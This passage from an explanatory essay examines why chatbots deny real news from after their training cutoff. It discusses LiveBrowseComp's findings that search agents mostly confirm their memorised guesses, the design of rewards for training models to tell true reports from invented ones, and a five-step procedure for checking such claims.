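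A similar comparison with ChatGPT is difficult. In April 2026, Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts for its chat products.

### Searching before denying

A search may turn up evidence that separates the true claim from the invented one, which a general rule can't do. When ChatGPT denied Maduro's capture, it probably hadn't searched, according to the Tow Center. The remedy is to make the model search before it says that a recent event didn't happen or that a document is fake.

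This differs from the usual arrangement, in which the system decides from the question whether to search. Leaked instructions for Claude 4, quoted by Willison, told it to search for information that was newer than its cutoff or changed quickly. If it was unclear whether a search was needed, Claude was to answer directly and offer to search. But a model with outdated information that Maduro is still in office may not search first, so it would deny the capture and then offer to check.

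A system could instead check each draft answer before the user sees it, and run a search if the draft denies something that could be recent. This needs far fewer searches than looking up every question, and it applies where a mistake does the most harm. It wouldn't catch stale answers such as "The pope is Francis", because they don't deny anything.

The April 2026 prompt for Opus 4.7 instructed Claude to look for missing information with any suitable tool before asking the user for it, and to search again if the results weren't relevant. Following these instructions still depends on the model recognising that it lacks information.

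### Do agents look for new facts or confirm old ones?

Search helps only if the model looks for the right thing and uses what it finds. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested whether search agents, which are models that look things up over many steps, discover answers or mainly check guesses they made from memory.

The researchers first tested six models without any tools on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 difficult questions meant to require long web searches. Given four attempts at each question, the models got between 20.4% and 44.5% of the questions right at least once, so much of what looked like successful searching could have come from memory.

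They then used a version of the test with a fixed collection of documents and removed every document that supported the correct answer. The agents could still search, but found only irrelevant or misleading pages. Their average success rate was 6.2%, compared with 26.1% when they had no search. MiniMax M2.5's rate fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

*LiveBrowseComp* interprets this as agents using search to confirm their own guesses and going wrong when they find no confirmation. But the agents gave up correct answers, which they would have kept if they were simply relying on memory. They seem to have done so because the search found nothing or because they followed the misleading pages. With recent news, the same habit could lead a model that was willing to accept an event to deny it when a search finds nothing.

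The researchers also found that more than half of the agents' searches used information that had first appeared in the agent's own reasoning instead of in the search results, and the share passed 60% later in the process. When agents found a document that supported the correct answer, they used it less than a third of the time. The researchers counted a document as used if its evidence appeared in the agent's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds, so they may have missed later uses.

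Suppose a model that learned in training that Francis is pope has to check the ABC News report. Searching for "Pope Francis artificial intelligence September 2026" assumes he is still pope, and the results may include his own earlier remarks on AI. Searching for "current pope" doesn't assume either answer. Even the first search would probably reveal the truth about an election this famous, but for a change of mayor in a small town, the wording could determine whether the model finds the update.

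To keep models from answering from memory, the researchers wrote 335 new questions that each required a fact published in the previous 90 days. They left out globally prominent events because models might learn about those through later updates. All 11 models scored below 2% without search. With search, they scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The paper's summary says scores were 25 to 40 percentage points lower than on BrowseComp, but its results table shows drops of about 14 to 36 points.

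People who tried both sets solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, so the new questions don't seem to be inherently harder. MiniMax M2.5, which had answered the most BrowseComp questions from memory, scored lowest on the new ones, which fits the explanation that memory had inflated its BrowseComp score.

These agents found new facts, but less well than their BrowseComp scores suggested. The strongest, such as GPT-5.4, are no longer current. The questions were much harder than ordinary news queries because the researchers dropped any that one of three people could solve within 30 minutes. Above all, the benchmark contains no invented events and leaves out the kind of major news that chatbots have denied. It therefore can't measure how often a model would still deny Maduro's capture after searching, though the results show that finding the right document isn't enough.

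### Training on true and invented updates together

Besides giving a model instructions and search tools, a developer could train it on reports of recent events, some true and some invented, and reward it for telling them apart. *LiveBrowseComp* recommends a related kind of training, which rewards agents for following evidence instead of guessing an answer and then checking it, but doesn't test it.

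The most relevant results come from the experiments on persuasive arguments and on Kanaan and colleagues' false notices. These results support training on both true and false examples, but neither set of experiments measured whether models accept news from after their cutoffs.

Developers already have plenty of suitable true reports in the news from the months between a model's cutoff and its release, which the model hasn't seen. They would need to pair each one with an invented report, matched as closely as in a valid test.

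The reward also has to make abstention worthwhile. Suppose a model gets 1 point for a correct verdict, 0 for abstaining, and loses *k* points for a wrong verdict. If the report is true with probability *p*, accepting it earns on average

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*),

which is above 0 only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With *k* = 3, the model should accept reports that are more than 75% likely to be true, deny those below 25%, and abstain in between. A single report that made a new pope 69% likely would lead to abstention.

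This reward doesn't prevent every mistaken denial. If a startling report has a 1% chance of being true, denying it earns 0.99 − 0.03 = 0.96 points on average, much more than abstaining. Even a perfectly calibrated model would deny the one such report in a hundred that is true. At that probability, abstaining would score higher only if the penalty for a wrong denial exceeded 99 points.

Rewarding a search is more practical. If a search always settled the matter and the developer deducted *s* points for it, searching would earn 1 − *s*. This beats an immediate denial worth 0.96 only if *s* is below 0.04. So a developer who penalizes searches even moderately in training could teach the model to skip them for the most surprising news, where it is already confident that the story is false.

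The training mixture also matters, because if half of its startling reports are true, the model may learn to believe about half of those it sees later, even on a service that collects hoaxes. It may also simply memorise the true events it saw in training. The developer therefore has to test it on still later events, count both the real events it rejects and the invented ones it accepts, and vary the share of true reports.

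### A combined procedure

The following five steps combine the remedies with the earlier findings on dates, evidence and sources. Nobody has tested the steps as a whole. An operator could write them into a system prompt or build some of them into the software around the model.

1. **Date.** State today's date and the model's cutoff, and have the model write down how much time has passed. If the claimed event could fall after the cutoff or in the thin months just before it, the lack of any memory of it counts for little or nothing.
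2. **Kind of change.** Decide whether the change was scheduled, likely at some point, or unanticipated. This sets how much evidence the claim needs, but can't refute it.
3. **Search.** Use wording that could turn up evidence on either side, such as "current pope". Search before any denial.
4. **Independence.** Find out where each report got its information, and count reports that copy one another as one. Look for sources that had their own access to the event, and for later coverage that depends on it having happened.
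5. **Wording.** Say what the sources show and when they are from. Deny the claim only on the basis of evidence against it, and name that evidence. If there isn't enough either way, say so and still do whatever part of the task doesn't depend on the answer.

In late September 2026, one user might paste the true ABC News report about Pope Leo XIV into a chat with a model whose cutoff is March 2025, and another might paste in an equally well-written article about the invented Pope Paul VII.

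| Step | True claim: Leo XIV | Invented claim: Paul VII |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 18 months have passed, so missing memory is no evidence | Same |
| Kind of change | A new pope was likely at some point; with one decent report, about 69% likely | Same |
| Search for "current pope" | The Vatican and news organisations name Leo XIV | The same sources name Leo XIV |
| Independence | Reporters in Rome covered the election, and later reports describe Leo's work as pope | The only support for Paul VII is the pasted article |
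| Wording | Accept the report and write the summary | Say that the cardinals elected Prevost, who became Leo XIV, and that the article is wrong |

The first two steps keep the model from rejecting the claim about Leo before it has looked for evidence. They can't show which claim is true, and they aren't meant to. The search results then justify accepting the claim about Leo and denying the one about Paul VII. Unlike ChatGPT's denial of Maduro's capture, this denial rests on evidence of what happened.

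If the model can't search, it follows the procedure by giving both users almost the same reply. It could write, "The article reports a new pope. My information ends in March 2025, when Francis was pope, so I can't confirm who succeeded him." It can then summarise either article, attributing the claims to the article. This avoids denying the real event, but the second user may still believe that Paul VII is pope.

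The invented Paul VII is also easy to refute, because there is normally only one pope and the search shows who he is. The invented claim that Portugal abolished its income tax last month is harder, since a search probably won't find a direct denial. The model would have to look for something that couldn't exist if the claim were true, such as a tax authority page from this week that lists the current rates. If it finds none, a lack of coverage is fairly strong evidence against such a major change after a month, but weak evidence after ten minutes. For a local accident, it may be weak evidence even after a year, and the model should then say only that it found no other report.

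A model may also follow each step correctly and then ignore the result, as some did in the experiment with past appointments. Software could enforce some of the steps, for instance by calculating the time since the cutoff and blocking a denial until a search has run. But the model would still have to judge whether the sources are independent and support the claim, and agents in LiveBrowseComp often failed to use the right document even after finding it.
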